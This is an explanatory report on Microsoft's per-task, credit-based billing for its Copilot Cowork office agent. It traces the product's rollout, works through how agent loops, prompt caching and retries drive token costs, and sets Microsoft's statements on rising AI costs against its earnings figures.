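# Microsoft's usage-based pricing for Copilot Cowork

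## What Copilot Cowork is and what changed in June 2026

On 16 June 2026 Microsoft began charging customers for each task they give Copilot Cowork, the AI agent in its Microsoft 365 office software, based on how much computing the task uses. In addition to this charge, an organisation must have a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, which retails for $30 per user per month, for every employee who will use Cowork (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*). Microsoft told administrators in *Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026) that, for Cowork, "no usage is bundled" with the licence.

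Cowork is an agent, an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It drafts documents, builds spreadsheets, sends emails and books meetings. It runs on a large language model, and providers usually measure and price the use of such models in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model takes in and produces.

The per-user licence is a fixed monthly fee for one person, regardless of use. Usage-based billing charges for the amount of a service consumed, which Microsoft counts in Copilot Credits at a list price of one cent each. Microsoft now adds usage-based billing on top of the licence, which it says can act as an "entry point" to metered services.

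The fixed licence fee still covers Copilot Chat, the Copilot features in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and ready-made agents such as Researcher and Analyst, according to Microsoft's launch post, *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. Summarising a document therefore adds to the bill only if an employee gives it to Cowork instead of asking Copilot.

### One assignment, from request to result

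Microsoft has used the example of preparing for a customer meeting since it announced the product in *Copilot Cowork*, and the example shows well enough what the meter measures.

The employee opens Cowork and describes the result they want. A request as short as "Prep me for Thursday's client review" would work, but Microsoft advises people to also specify which emails and files to use, what to deliver and where to save it, what to leave out, and which actions need approval. Cowork then breaks the request into steps and starts on them. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, the agent searches the employee's emails, meetings, chats, files and calendar through Work IQ, the layer of Microsoft 365 that connects them, and it can find material the employee never pointed to. It loads "skills" as needed, such as those for Word documents, PowerPoint and scheduling. Progress messages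 appear in the conversation, and the employee can watch, pause the run or add an instruction partway through. They can also close the laptop while Cowork works, because everything runs in Microsoft's cloud.

Cowork pauses at some steps for the employee's input. If the request is unclear, it asks a question and offers a set of answers. Before it sends an email, posts in Teams or schedules a meeting, it shows a preview for the employee to approve or cancel. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* adds that the employee can waive the prompt for similar actions, but only for the rest of that conversation.

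By the end, the user has a briefing document, a supporting analysis and a slide deck, all saved in Microsoft 365. The user also has preparation time on the calendar and a draft status email to the customer with the latest files attached.

In its launch post, Microsoft promises a completed result, "not just a draft or a recommendation". But its *Application card*, a technical description of the product, tells users to treat documents and emails from Cowork as drafts and warns that complex tasks with many dependencies might not complete as expected. This difference matters more under usage-based pricing. Microsoft lists model responses, tool and skill calls, image generation and browser tasks as billable, and nothing in that list depends on the quality of the result.

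In Copilot Chat, a person writes a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. According to Microsoft, a Chat request takes seconds to minutes, while a Cowork task takes minutes to hours. Cowork takes longer because one prompt can start a long series of model calls, with searches and file edits in between, without further prompts from the user.

The boundary between the two has since become harder for employees to see. By late November 2026, Microsoft had put Chat and Cowork on one start page, Home, with an automatic setting that picks "the right mode, models, and effort" for a request. If "mode" includes the choice between Chat and Cowork, which is the natural reading, the automatic setting can now determine whether a request is covered by the fixed fee or billed by usage.

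### Anthropic's technology in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on AI from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic released its own agent, Claude Cowork, in mid-January 2026, and investors began to worry that such agents would reduce the need for conventional business software. Microsoft's shares fell more than 14% between that release and the announcement of Copilot Cowork, according to Kahn (2026) in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*.

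The name reflects the technology that Copilot Cowork shares with Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Jared Spataro, who leads marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, told Kahn that Copilot Cowork uses Claude to reason and the same "agentic harness" as Anthropic's product. A harness is the software around a model that lets it operate other programs and limits what it may do. Claude Cowork ran on the user's device, whereas Copilot Cowork runs in the cloud, inside the customer's tenant (the organisation's walled-off area of Microsoft 365), under the permissions and security rules that already apply there.

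Spataro presented this as a safety feature, and for many companies it probably is one. It also means that Microsoft supplies the infrastructure that keeps a long task running, which is one of the things Cowork customers now pay for. Cowork still relied mainly on Claude after the preview ended. On launch day, the generally available version ran only on Anthropic's models, while customers in Microsoft's early-access scheme could also choose OpenAI's GPT 5.5.

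### From the March announcement to the first bills

Microsoft announced Cowork on 9 March 2026, when a small set of customers was already testing it. The company gave no prices, but it planned to include some usage in the $30 licence and let customers buy more, as Aditya Soni reported for Reuters that day. When Kahn asked whether agents would push Microsoft away from charging per user, Spataro answered that "customers want per user right now" and added that this might not last.

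On 30 March, Cowork reached the Frontier programme, through which Microsoft gives customers early access to unfinished features. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026) lists a Copilot licence, enrolment in Frontier and permission for Anthropic to process data as requirements. The preview was available only in English and had no separate charge. Cowork was on by default for most eligible organisations, but administrators had to switch it on in the European Union, where Microsoft has promised to keep customers' data within set boundaries.

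Eleven weeks later, on 16 June, Microsoft made Cowork generally available worldwide and started billing for it. Cowork, previously on by default, is now off until an administrator enables it and sets up payment. This is a sensible precaution, because the cost depends on what employees ask it to do.

Organisations that had taken part in the preview got two more weeks before charges began. Microsoft's descriptions of who qualified differ slightly. The launch post gives the grace period to any organisation with at least one user who had tried Cowork in Frontier, while the general notice to administrators refers to the individual users who had. A second notice, Microsoft's *Cowork in Frontier* (2026), resolves most of this discrepancy. Existing users could continue through 30 June without billing set up, and administrators of organisations with at least one active user could add more Frontier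 users at no cost. From 23 June, those users saw a banner with the expiry date. Charging began for them on 1 July, and users whose organisations had not set up billing lost access, though Microsoft kept their conversations and files for when access was restored. Organisations new to Cowork paid from their first task.

Microsoft said that more than half of the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue, had used Cowork during the free preview, and called it the fastest-growing feature in the history of the Frontier programme. It named Accenture, Capital Group, Koch and Zurich Insurance among the users. That is remarkable reach for a product eleven weeks into a preview, but a company with six users counts the same as one with sixty thousand, and Microsoft did not publish the number of people or tasks behind the figure. In late November, after five months of billing,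 Microsoft's product page still gave the share as "over half", which doesn't show whether use grew or shrank once customers had to pay.

### What "per task" means, and what came before

Copilot Cowork is billed per task, but there is no fixed price for a given type of task, such as a slide deck or a report. Microsoft calculates the price of each task afterwards, from the computing and other resources it used. Charles Lamanna, the company's executive vice president for Copilot and agents, told the news agency AFP that it is "like you're filling up your gas tank at the pump" (Dawn, *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing*, 2026). Microsoft posts the price per unit, and the total depends on how many units the task uses.

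Costs can vary even within one kind of task. In June, Quisitive, a consultancy that works with Microsoft products, passed on Microsoft's planning estimates, which put a customer meeting briefing built from emails, calendar, customer records and a template at roughly 400 to 600 credits, or $4 to $6. Microsoft calls even that range rough. *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's running log of Cowork releases, explains that by late August users could choose how much effort Cowork should put into a task and that higher effort uses more credits (ilyagrebnov, 2026), so identically worded requests can cost different amounts on different days.

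Microsoft treats each Cowork conversation as one task, even if it includes several prompts. If the employee later asks for a shorter deck in the same conversation, that work is part of the same task.

Before the new billing began on 16 June, Cowork was a preview open to people who already had a Copilot licence, and Microsoft had never sold it at a settled price. AFP's story contrasts the new billing with an "old system" of user licences, which could wrongly suggest that companies had been buying Cowork for a flat fee. In March, Microsoft planned to include some Cowork usage in the $30 licence, but by June the licence included none. Microsoft's launch post and notices to administrators don't mention this difference. The distinction may matter little to the finance department of a company in the preview, which went from paying nothing for Cowork to paying for it either way. But it means there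 is no earlier commercial price to compare with the new one.

### Whether this was a first for Microsoft

Microsoft already had usage-based pricing before Cowork, so AFP's opening claim that the company was changing how it charges for its software "for the first time in two decades" is wrong as stated. Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing platform, has long charged for what customers consume. Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building custom agents, has a pay-as-you-go meter that Cowork also uses. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*, pay-as-you-go customers buy Cowork's credits through that meter, and the spending counts towards any sum they have committed to spend on Azure.

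That guidance describes the arrangement as it stood in the autumn, so it cannot show by itself that the metering system existed before Cowork. Microsoft's billing overview from launch day is better evidence that Cowork joined a system already in use. The overview allowed organisations to pay for Cowork from credit capacity they already held, and it referred administrators to a separate page for managing other pay-as-you-go services.

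GitHub, Microsoft's subsidiary for programmers, had already moved its own Copilot to usage-based billing on 1 June, as Foley reported. AFP's story also mentions the GitHub change, a few paragraphs below its opening line.

Lamanna's own claim was narrower. He called the new billing "a big evolution" for the office software business, which had run on user subscriptions for about two decades. The claim has some merit there. People who use Word and Outlook at work are used to a fee per user that doesn't vary with use, but with Cowork a licensed employee can incur a further charge from inside the same application. Even so, Microsoft kept the subscription and added usage charges to it. It has since begun extending the arrangement. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that usage-based billing would be on by default for new Copilot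 Business subscriptions bought through Microsoft's resellers.

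## How an agent uses computing power on a task

Most of the computing power an agent uses on a task goes into a language model reading text, much of it many times. As a result, doubling the number of steps can more than triple the cost.

### The agent loop

A language model keeps no memory between one call and the next. Whatever it needs to know at a given step, the harness has to send again. The context is everything the model reads at that step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and an office agent works in much the same way:

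1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and either gives a final answer or asks for a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for a client's name.
3. If the model asked for a tool, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the request and the tool's result to the end of the context, and the model reads the whole thing again.

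The loop ends when the model answers without asking for another tool.

An agent preparing for a client meeting might search the calendar, then the emails with the client, then last quarter's files. By the time it starts on the slides, its context holds all the emails and files it has opened, and the model processes them again before each edit to the deck. If the employee later asks for a shorter deck in the same conversation, the model processes that history along with the new request.

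Suppose the context starts at c tokens and grows by g tokens a step. The model reads c tokens at the first step, c + g at the second and c + 2g at the third. Over n steps the total is

n × c + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps, so in a long task it is much larger than the first. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) calls the result a "context snowball".

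GitHub's traffic shows the same pattern. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study done largely at Microsoft, analysed a sample of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median model call took in 68,000 tokens and produced 247. On average, 48% of the input was conversation history, 28% came from tool calls and 14% was standing instructions. The output counts exclude reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem before answering, so the actual output was higher.

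### What 20 steps cost

Providers charge separately for input and output. Output costs more per token because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The older Opus 4.8 has the same prices, which were already in place when Cowork billing began in June.

In a task of 20 steps, the context might start at 20,000 tokens and grow by 5,000 a step, of which the model writes 1,000 and the tool returns the rest. The model would read 1.35 million tokens in total, costing $6.75, and write 20,000, costing 50 cents, for a total of $7.25. With 40 steps, it would read 4.7 million tokens and the total would be $24.50, about 3.4 times as much for twice the steps. One chat answer, with 5,000 tokens read and 500 written, costs about 4 cents.

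These are list prices for using the model directly. Microsoft bills Cowork in Copilot Credits at its own rates, and may well pay Anthropic less than list price because it is such a large customer.

The total depends heavily on the assumed 5,000 tokens a step. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) reports an average result of 14,319 tokens across 1,465 tool calls from a system in real use, or 2,909 if the software gives the model a short summary of large results. At 14,319 tokens a step, the 20-step task would need about 3.1 million input tokens, compared with about 950,000 at 2,909. A single document can add even more. Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens. An agent that opened one at its first step would reread it at each of the other 19, adding nearly 2.4 million input tokens.

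### Reuse of stored context

Providers rarely charge full price for this repetition. Each context begins with exactly the same text as the one before it, so the provider can store its processing of that text and continue from there, which is called prompt caching. With Opus 5, storing text for five minutes costs $6.25 per million tokens, a little more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs only 50 cents. The newer Opus 5.5 costs less in every category, at $4 per million tokens for input, $20 for output, $5 for storing and 20 cents for reading back.

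The table shows the cost of the example without caching and with ideal caching, where there is one charge to store each piece of text, which the agent then reads back at every later step.

| Model and caching | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, none | $7.25 | $24.50 |
| Opus 5, ideal | $1.84 | $4.59 |
| Opus 5.5, none | $5.80 | $19.60 |
| Opus 5.5, ideal | $1.22 | $2.77 |

According to Bolin, cache hits make the model's computing grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. The cost still grows somewhat faster than the conversation, because the provider charges a small amount for every cached token each time it is read. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost with caching by 2.5 on Opus 5 and by about 2.3 on Opus 5.5.

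A cache is also easy to break because it works only if the new context begins exactly as the old one did. Changing the model or the set of tools partway through a task forces the next model call to process the text again. OpenAI's engineers once introduced a bug that listed the same tools in a varying order, which was enough to cause cache misses.

Liu and colleagues measured how much of the model's input came from the cache in real use. In the first model call after a user's message, the share was about 45%. It rose to 86% in the second call and stayed at 92–94% from the third. When the user sent another message, the share fell to 55% on average, or to 8% if the model had changed in between. Pauses of under two minutes had little effect, but after more than ten minutes the cache was nearly always gone.

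That could matter for Cowork, which stops for approval before it sends an email. By the last step of the 20-step example, the context is 115,000 tokens. On Opus 5, reading it from the cache costs about 6 cents, and storing it again costs about 72 cents. If Cowork uses a five-minute cache, an employee who takes longer than that to approve an email at that point adds roughly a third to the task's original cost of $1.84. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, but storing context in it costs more.

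Shortening an agent's context to save money can instead raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. When the context nears the model's limit, agents replace the older history with a summary. This step, called compaction, resets the cache. In the GitHub data, compaction occurred in 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens.

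### Where the "1,000 times" figure comes from

The figure reported in the press, that agentic coding uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary query, comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 500 real programming problems to an agent called OpenHands, running on each of eight models, and repeated every problem four times. The average attempt used about 4.17 million tokens, roughly 1,200 times as many as the average conversation about code (3,390) and 3,500 times as many as the average single question about code (1,190).

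Only one of the eight authors on Bai and colleagues' paper lists a Microsoft affiliation, which is with Microsoft AI, alongside one with Stanford. The paper appears on Microsoft Research's website, and Microsoft Research has received some of the credit for the figure.

The 1,000-fold figure is sound as a count of tokens, but using it to estimate an agent's cost from the cost of a chat would give a result more than ten times too high. The average attempt cost $1.86, about 80 times the 2.3 cents for the average conversation. Most of the agent's tokens were repeat readings from the cache, at a small fraction of the normal price. The "ordinary query" is also narrow, since both comparisons involve questions about code and the conversations come from a 2023 dataset.

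Even at the lower price, repeat readings were the largest part of the bill in a breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model, Smékal (2026) found in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that output made up 51% of the cost but only 2.7% of the tokens, with 96% of the input coming from the cache. Smékal notes that the split depends on each provider's prices and on how often the cache works, so the two results are compatible. In the 20-step example with ideal caching on Opus 5, storing context accounts for 39% of the cost, reading it back for 34% and output for 27%.

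### Model, effort, retries and parallel agents

**Choice of model.** Models differ in price per token and in how much they read and write on the same task. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long professional tasks on a computer, GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 output tokens per task and completed around 14% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 225,000 and completed 20.5%. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, the cost per task at list prices ranged from 5.5 cents with GLM-4.7-Flash to $8.46 with OpenAI's Astra. A cheaper model can therefore save a lot of money if it is good enough for the job.

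Comparing prices per token can also mislead when models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic changed its method from version 4.7 onwards, and the same text now comes to about 30% more tokens.

**Reasoning effort.** Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Smékal ran five coding tasks a total of 2,700 times, and the typical cost rose from 11.7 cents at the lowest setting to 56.1 cents at the highest. Four of the five tasks had overall success rates of at least 98%, so the extra reasoning had little room to improve results. It may help more on harder tasks.

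**Retries.** When a tool fails, the agent usually tries again, with the error message added to its context. Liu and colleagues found such retry loops after 9% of user messages, with a median of 36 model calls each. In the most common type of request, where the agent mainly read files, the median was nine. Bai and colleagues found that models used more tokens on problems that all eight models failed than on problems that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. They suggest this is likely because models can't reliably tell when a task is beyond them, and so keep searching and rereading. Under token pricing, the customer pays for this extra work.

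**Parallel agents.** Some harnesses split a task among several agents, with another agent coordinating them. Each agent needs its own context, so the same material can end up in several contexts. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, this arrangement multiplied the cost per task by between 1.7 and 4.0, depending on the group of models. Compaction had a less predictable effect. It raised GPT-5.5's cost per task from 34 cents to $2.67 because the agent kept rechecking its earlier work.

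The machine that keeps the agent running costs little by comparison. Anthropic charges 8 cents per hour of running time for agents it hosts, plus a cent for each web search. In its example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 without caching costs 58 cents. But the example assumes only 50,000 input tokens for the whole hour, while the median for a single user message in GitHub's traffic was about 228,000.

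### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same task rarely cost the same. A model's output is partly random, and a small difference early on, such as which file the agent opens first, can lead to a longer path. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of the four attempts at each problem cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

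Smékal repeated each setting 15 times and reports a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, so the two studies agree well. The thirtyfold gap is real, but it's a poor guide to how much costs vary on an ordinary task.

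Wording had a smaller effect than one might expect. When Smékal shortened a full description of the task to a brief statement of what the user wanted, the cost rose by 30% on average across five tasks, and by 115% on one of them. The shorter wording did not make repeated runs more or less alike.

Differences between tasks and between people are larger. Liu and colleagues sorted GitHub's users into five types, whose average use per message ranged from 23,000 tokens to 1.1 million. Human judgements of difficulty help only a little in predicting which tasks will use the most tokens. In Bai and colleagues' data, about 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

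A higher bill doesn't mean better work, either. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agent more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

### From coding to office work

Researchers have studied coding agents far more closely than office agents, partly because code comes with tests that show whether the agent succeeded. Both kinds of agent run the same loop, so office agents should also reread material and benefit from caching. The amounts for coding agents apply less well to office agents, because they depend on how many steps a task takes and how much material each step adds.

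Routine clerical work can be very cheap. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 simulated jobs, such as coding invoices and processing refunds, in 840 runs. A typical run took 17 or 18 model calls, close to the 20 in the example above, but read only 23,000 to 28,000 tokens, about a fiftieth as many as in that example. At Opus 5's prices, such a run would cost around 15 cents without caching. The queues of items were short and the rules were already in the instructions, so there was little to reread. At low reasoning effort, the models did the work as correctly as at maximum effort and used about 43% fewer output tokens.

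Editing real documents takes more tokens. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Average use ranged from about 31,500 tokens per task with a restricted set of document tools to 665,000 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The harness doesn't explain all of that gap, because the averages cover different sets of models. The best model with the restricted tools passed only 14% of the tasks, while the best combination of model and harness in the study passed 67%.

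The most demanding tasks are the 200 professional assignments that Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set in *MKA*. The agent works from an average of seven files, including drawings, charts and scans, and usually has to deliver a report, slide deck or spreadsheet. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged about 7 million tokens and $5.63 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 about 20 million and $10.29, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 40 million and $35.28. Token use in office work varies by a factor of well over 1,000 between the invoices and these assignments, as much as it does between chat and coding agents.

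The simple formula is surprisingly accurate at this end of the range. Opus 5.5 took 91 turns on average. With the example's starting context and growth, the formula gives 22 million input tokens for 91 steps and a cost of about $8.50 with ideal caching. The measured figures were 20 million tokens and $10.29. Some of that agreement must be luck, but steady growth in context seems to be a fair description of long office tasks too.

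Cowork's pattern could differ from coding's for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues observe that steps depend more strictly on one another in coding than in applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. An office agent may therefore be able to do more in parallel, which saves time but can use more tokens. Second, office work has fewer automatic checks. A coding agent retries when a test fails, whereas the agents in *DocOps* often accepted spreadsheets that looked right but had missing or incorrect formulas. Fewer checks probably mean fewer retries and a smaller bill, but more errors for the employee to find.

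None of these studies measured Cowork. Redress Compliance's *Copilot Credits cost calculator*, made by a consultancy that advises software buyers, assumes 25,000 input tokens for a light Cowork task, 80,000 for a medium one and 600,000 for a heavy one. The light and medium figures are plausible for short jobs with little material, but the heavy figure looks low for the hardest work, since even Gemini 4 Carbon used more than ten times as many tokens on DeepMind's assignments.

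## Which costs were rising, and what Microsoft said about them

During 2026, prices for comparable AI models mostly held steady or fell, but people gave agents much more work, so Microsoft's total costs and its customers' bills went up. In the launch interviews and on the next two earnings calls, nobody from Microsoft said that Cowork's running costs had risen sharply after launch, although the press described costs as "soaring."

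"Rising costs" can mean five different things:

| What might be rising | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Price of a token | Steady or lower for comparable models |
| Tokens used per task | Much higher for agents than for chat, with no published trend for Cowork |
| Tasks per user | Probably rising across Copilot, with no figure for Cowork |
| Microsoft's total cost to serve | Rising, with Cowork's share unknown |
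| The customer's bill | Rising, and for Cowork it started from zero |

### What Microsoft said at launch

On launch day, Lamanna said testing had shown that Microsoft could not offer Cowork for unlimited use, according to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork*. Some users "do hundreds of tasks a week", he said, and "the consequence is the costs can go very high".

He didn't specify whose costs he meant, but they were most likely Microsoft's, because customers had paid nothing extra for Cowork during the preview. He described how expensive a heavy user can be, but didn't say that costs were increasing. He was speaking on the day Cowork went on sale, so he couldn't have known what would happen to costs afterwards.

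In its launch post, Microsoft wrote that long-running agent work "requires significant compute resources". It predicted that cheaper models, better matching of models to tasks, and more efficient retrieval and tool use would "continue to reduce cost over time". The word "continue" implies that costs were already falling. Microsoft gave no figures for this and did not distinguish its own costs from the prices customers pay.

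AFP wrote of the "soaring cost of artificial intelligence" in its launch-day story in Dawn, but did not attribute the phrase to anyone at Microsoft or give a figure for the increase. It explained that agents need far more computing power than chatbots or search engines, and that some people use them much more than others. Those are good reasons to expect high and uneven costs, but they don't show that costs were rising. Lamanna told AFP that usage-based billing was "the only way to make the model work", which is a claim about pricing rather than rising costs.

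Other outlets overstated his remarks further. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork moves to usage-based billing and may tap DeepSeek* reported that he told Axios flat-rate pricing "isn't sustainable". Axios had reported only that he ruled out unlimited use, which leaves room for a flat fee with a monthly allowance. The Miami Herald took him to mean that Microsoft's earlier pricing of the product "could not hold", but Cowork had never had its own price.

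### The price of a token

Cowork launched on Anthropic's Claude, whose list prices stayed the same from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Input and output prices then fell 20% with Opus 5.5.

Providers' own costs may be falling faster. In March, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2030 providers would pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run a model with a trillion parameters, the values a model learns in training. The forecast assumes a fixed model size, and the projected costs are considerably higher if providers use a typical mix of chips instead of the most advanced ones. Gartner also expects providers to keep some of the savings. In a June forecast about coding tools, Gartner (2026) expected model prices to rise as providers try to cover their infrastructure costs and become profitable. Both forecasts could be right, in which case customers would see little of the savings.

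Microsoft also sells models to other companies through Foundry, part of Azure. On the October earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said Microsoft had seen "higher token pricing than we expected" (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). She connected this to demand for high-quality models. Customers probably chose more expensive models, which raises the average price even if no individual model's price goes up.

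Hardware became more expensive. In April, Microsoft expected $190 billion in capital investments in calendar 2026 and attributed $25 billion of that to higher component prices (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Other things being equal, higher hardware prices make every token cost more to produce.

Microsoft was also getting more work out of its hardware. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that Copilot's throughput, the amount of work its systems can process in a given time, had quadrupled since the start of the year. In October it reported a further increase of over 50% in one quarter. A fourfold increase on the same equipment would cut the hardware cost of each unit of work by three-quarters. Cowork may have benefited less, because it relied mainly on models that Microsoft buys from Anthropic.

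### Tokens per task and Gartner's fivefold forecast

Agents use more tokens than chatbots because they keep reprocessing a growing context. In March, Gartner estimated that they use 5 to 30 times as many per task. That estimate compares two kinds of product, so it doesn't show whether a given agent uses more tokens than it did six months ago. Microsoft has reported that one of its own models reduced median token use in GitHub Copilot by 10%, but it has not given a comparable figure for Cowork.

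On 17 August, Gartner (2026) predicted that "AI inference costs per agentic workflow" would increase more than fivefold through 2028. Inference means running a trained model. Gartner argues that as models become cheaper to run, companies use the savings to build more ambitious products on more powerful models, and those products use so many more tokens that the total cost still rises. Will Sommer, a Gartner analyst, expects each generation of AI to need "more, and often more expensive, tokens".

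Gartner's announcement does not give a starting year, a definition of a workflow, a cost in dollars or the assumed fall in token costs. If token costs fell steadily by 90% over five years, as in the March forecast, they would drop about 37% a year, or about 60% over two years. A workflow whose cost rose fivefold in those two years would have to use about 12.5 times as many tokens, or fewer if it also moved to a more expensive model.

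A change of model can account for a good part of that large increase. In *MKA*, the study by Singh and colleagues described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cost 3.4 times as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5 on professional assignments. Gartner has not published its method, so the direction of its forecast is easier to trust than the number.

If Gartner is right about token costs, the same meeting briefing should get cheaper by 2028, not five times as expensive, while the typical assignment becomes larger and more complex. Gartner's forecast and Microsoft's prediction of falling costs can therefore both come true.

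In the August announcement, Gartner also estimates that giving a task to an agent already costs the provider at least five times as much as a basic chatbot interaction. This estimate is separate from the forecast, which also uses the figure "five times". Both figures describe costs for companies that build AI products, such as Microsoft, and customers' prices may change differently.

### Tasks per user

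Lamanna's "hundreds of tasks a week" is far above what Microsoft expects from most people. Microsoft's planning model uses a range of 22 to 38 tasks per user per month, according to *Copilot Cowork just got a price tag* (2026). Someone who runs 200 tasks a week runs about 870 a month, or 23 times the top of that range. If all were light tasks, which the article prices at about $1.25 each, the customer would pay nearly $1,100 a month. Microsoft hasn't said how many users ran hundreds of tasks a week.

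People were using Copilot as a whole more. In July, Microsoft said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. In October, chief executive Satya Nadella said that "automated tasks" had nearly doubled since July and that daily users had risen by nearly 50% over the quarter. If the two figures cover the same people and period, automated tasks per daily user rose by about a third. This estimate is rough because Nadella didn't define an automated task.

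Total use would have risen even if each person's use had stayed the same, because paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licences rose from 20 million in April to over 30 million in July. According to Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, Goldman Sachs expects token use to keep rising across the industry, with agents driving a 24-fold increase by 2030.

### What Microsoft pays for models

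Microsoft's cost to serve includes what it pays other companies for their models. In January, before Microsoft announced Cowork, The Information reported that the company was on pace to spend nearly $500 million a year on Anthropic's AI for its products.

About two weeks before Cowork went on sale, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on its own models, said "We pay a lot of money to Anthropic" and that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*, Microsoft has discounted access to OpenAI's models through 2032 but no comparable arrangement with Anthropic. Cowork launched on Anthropic's models, which Microsoft therefore had more reason to consider expensive than OpenAI's.

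Replacing those models will take time. Microsoft's own models still handled only a small fraction of AI requests in Excel and Outlook in July, according to The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*.

Microsoft pays Anthropic for Claude, but Anthropic has committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure. Microsoft also recorded a $3.2 billion gain in the April–June quarter on its investment in Anthropic. Neither the commitment nor the gain makes a Cowork task cheaper to run.

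### Microsoft's financial results

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. The table shows it for Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and the business version of Microsoft 365, alongside capital spending for the whole company.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Cloud gross margin | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | $59.3 billion | 65% | $41 billion |
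| July–September | $63.9 billion | 66% | $45.2 billion |
| October–December (forecast) | not given | about 65% | over $50 billion |

Based on these figures, Microsoft's cloud services cost about $21 billion to provide in the first of these quarters and $22 billion in the second. Costs rose between the two quarters, but more slowly than revenue. The margin was lower than a year earlier in both quarters, and Hood's first explanation both times was that Azure made up more of the sales. In July she also named AI infrastructure and growing use of Microsoft's products. In October she mentioned neither and said margins on individual products had improved, mainly in Azure.

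Capital spending grew fastest. It was 71% higher in April–June than a year earlier, according to *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion*. Most of it went to chips and other equipment that will run AI and ordinary cloud services for years, so it is a poor measure of what a task costs today.

In the January to March quarter, direct costs in the division that included Microsoft 365 rose by $680 million, or 12%. Microsoft attributed the increase to AI infrastructure for growth in Copilot licences and usage. Cowork reached the Frontier programme one day before that quarter ended, so it can't explain much of the increase. The division's margin still rose slightly because of efficiency gains.

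The margin fell slightly in the following quarter, and Hood cited increased use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cowork was in its free preview for most of that quarter and may well have contributed. But Microsoft also added about ten million Copilot licences, and Hood didn't mention Cowork as a cause.

Microsoft has been clearer about the costs of GitHub Copilot. From January to March, direct costs in the division that included Azure and GitHub rose by $4.8 billion, or 47%, and Microsoft named GitHub Copilot use as one of the causes. In July, Hood said that growing use had reduced the division's margins, but that margins improved during the quarter with the June switch to usage-based pricing. This is the best evidence in Microsoft's accounts that heavy use of an AI product was expensive enough to affect profits, though the product is for programmers rather than office workers.

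### Why the results cannot isolate Cowork

Cowork is probably too small to see in figures of this size. The payments to Anthropic that The Information reported, $500 million a year or $125 million a quarter, would have been about 0.4% of Microsoft's roughly $30 billion in company-wide direct costs for July–September. Even if Cowork had increased those payments tenfold, they would have been only about 4%.

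A change in the mix of sales can also hide changes in an individual product's margin. Suppose a company earns a 60% margin on cloud computing and 80% on office software, with equal sales of each, for an average of 70%. If both margins improve by one point but cloud computing grows to 70% of sales, the average falls to 67%. Microsoft's lower cloud margin therefore doesn't show whether Cowork became cheaper or more expensive to run.

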